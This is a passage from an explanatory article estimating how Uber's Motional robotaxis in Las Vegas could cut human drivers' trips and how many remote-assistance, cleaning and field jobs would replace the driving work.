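But Uber could still need drivers at the peaks while needing far fewer hours from them. In the earlier example of a district with 30 robotaxis, human drivers got trips only after 6 p.m. A driver who is free in the evenings might do well there, but a parent who drives while the children are at school would have no work.

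Growth in the number of rides depends mainly on price. If robotaxis eventually became cheap enough to halve fares, people would take more rides, and some of those would go to human drivers at busy times. Drivers would have to accept the lower fares too, unless Uber paid them more than riders paid for the trip, so more trips would not necessarily mean more income.

Uber's New Jersey proposal would reserve 85 per cent of a platform's trips for human drivers, which offers a test of its commitment to them in Las Vegas. In 2019 Uber had 67 per cent of Nevada's ride-hail revenue, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal. If it has the same share of Clark County's 50 million annual trips, it arranges about 92,000 a day. At 20 trips a day each, the 1,000 robotaxis on its Nevada permit could provide 22 per cent of those, more than the 15 per cent its proposal would allow. About 690 cars would be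 enough to reach that limit.

### Jobs around an empty driver's seat

While Motional's cars carried safety operators, the service used more labour than an ordinary Uber because it needed remote agents and depot staff as well as a person at the wheel of each car. Uber's drivers lost trips, but Motional paid someone else to sit in the driver's seat for the same number of hours. The service stopped using operators on 2 December, although Motional still needs them for its test cars.

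The remaining jobs are remote assistance, cleaning, charging, inspection, repairs and going out to cars that get stuck. Here is a rough count for 1,000 robotaxis that each work ten hours a day, seven days a week, with employees working 40 hours:

| Work | Assumed staffing | Full-time jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Human driving replaced | One driver per car | 1,750 |
| Remote assistance | One agent per three cars | 583 |
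| Cleaning and charging | 30 minutes per car per day | 88 |
| Field response | One person per 50 cars | 35 |

The new jobs add up to 706, or about four for every ten that the cars replace. Most of them are in remote assistance, assuming one agent per three cars. That is roughly the ratio Motional had during testing in January, and the company has a strong incentive to use fewer agents. With one agent per 15 cars, remote assistance would provide only 117 jobs, and the total would fall to 240. Inspection and repairs would add some jobs, but human-driven cars need mechanics too. Las Vegas gets no factory work because Hyundai builds the robotaxis in Singapore.

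Drivers could apply for these jobs, and their knowledge of casino driveways would help them as remote agents. But the work has fixed shifts, and many people drive for Uber because they can stop whenever they like. Someone who drives for three hours after another job cannot easily switch to a night shift cleaning cars. The jobs also depend on one company's finances. Southern Nevada lost 129 of them when Motional halted its service in 2024.
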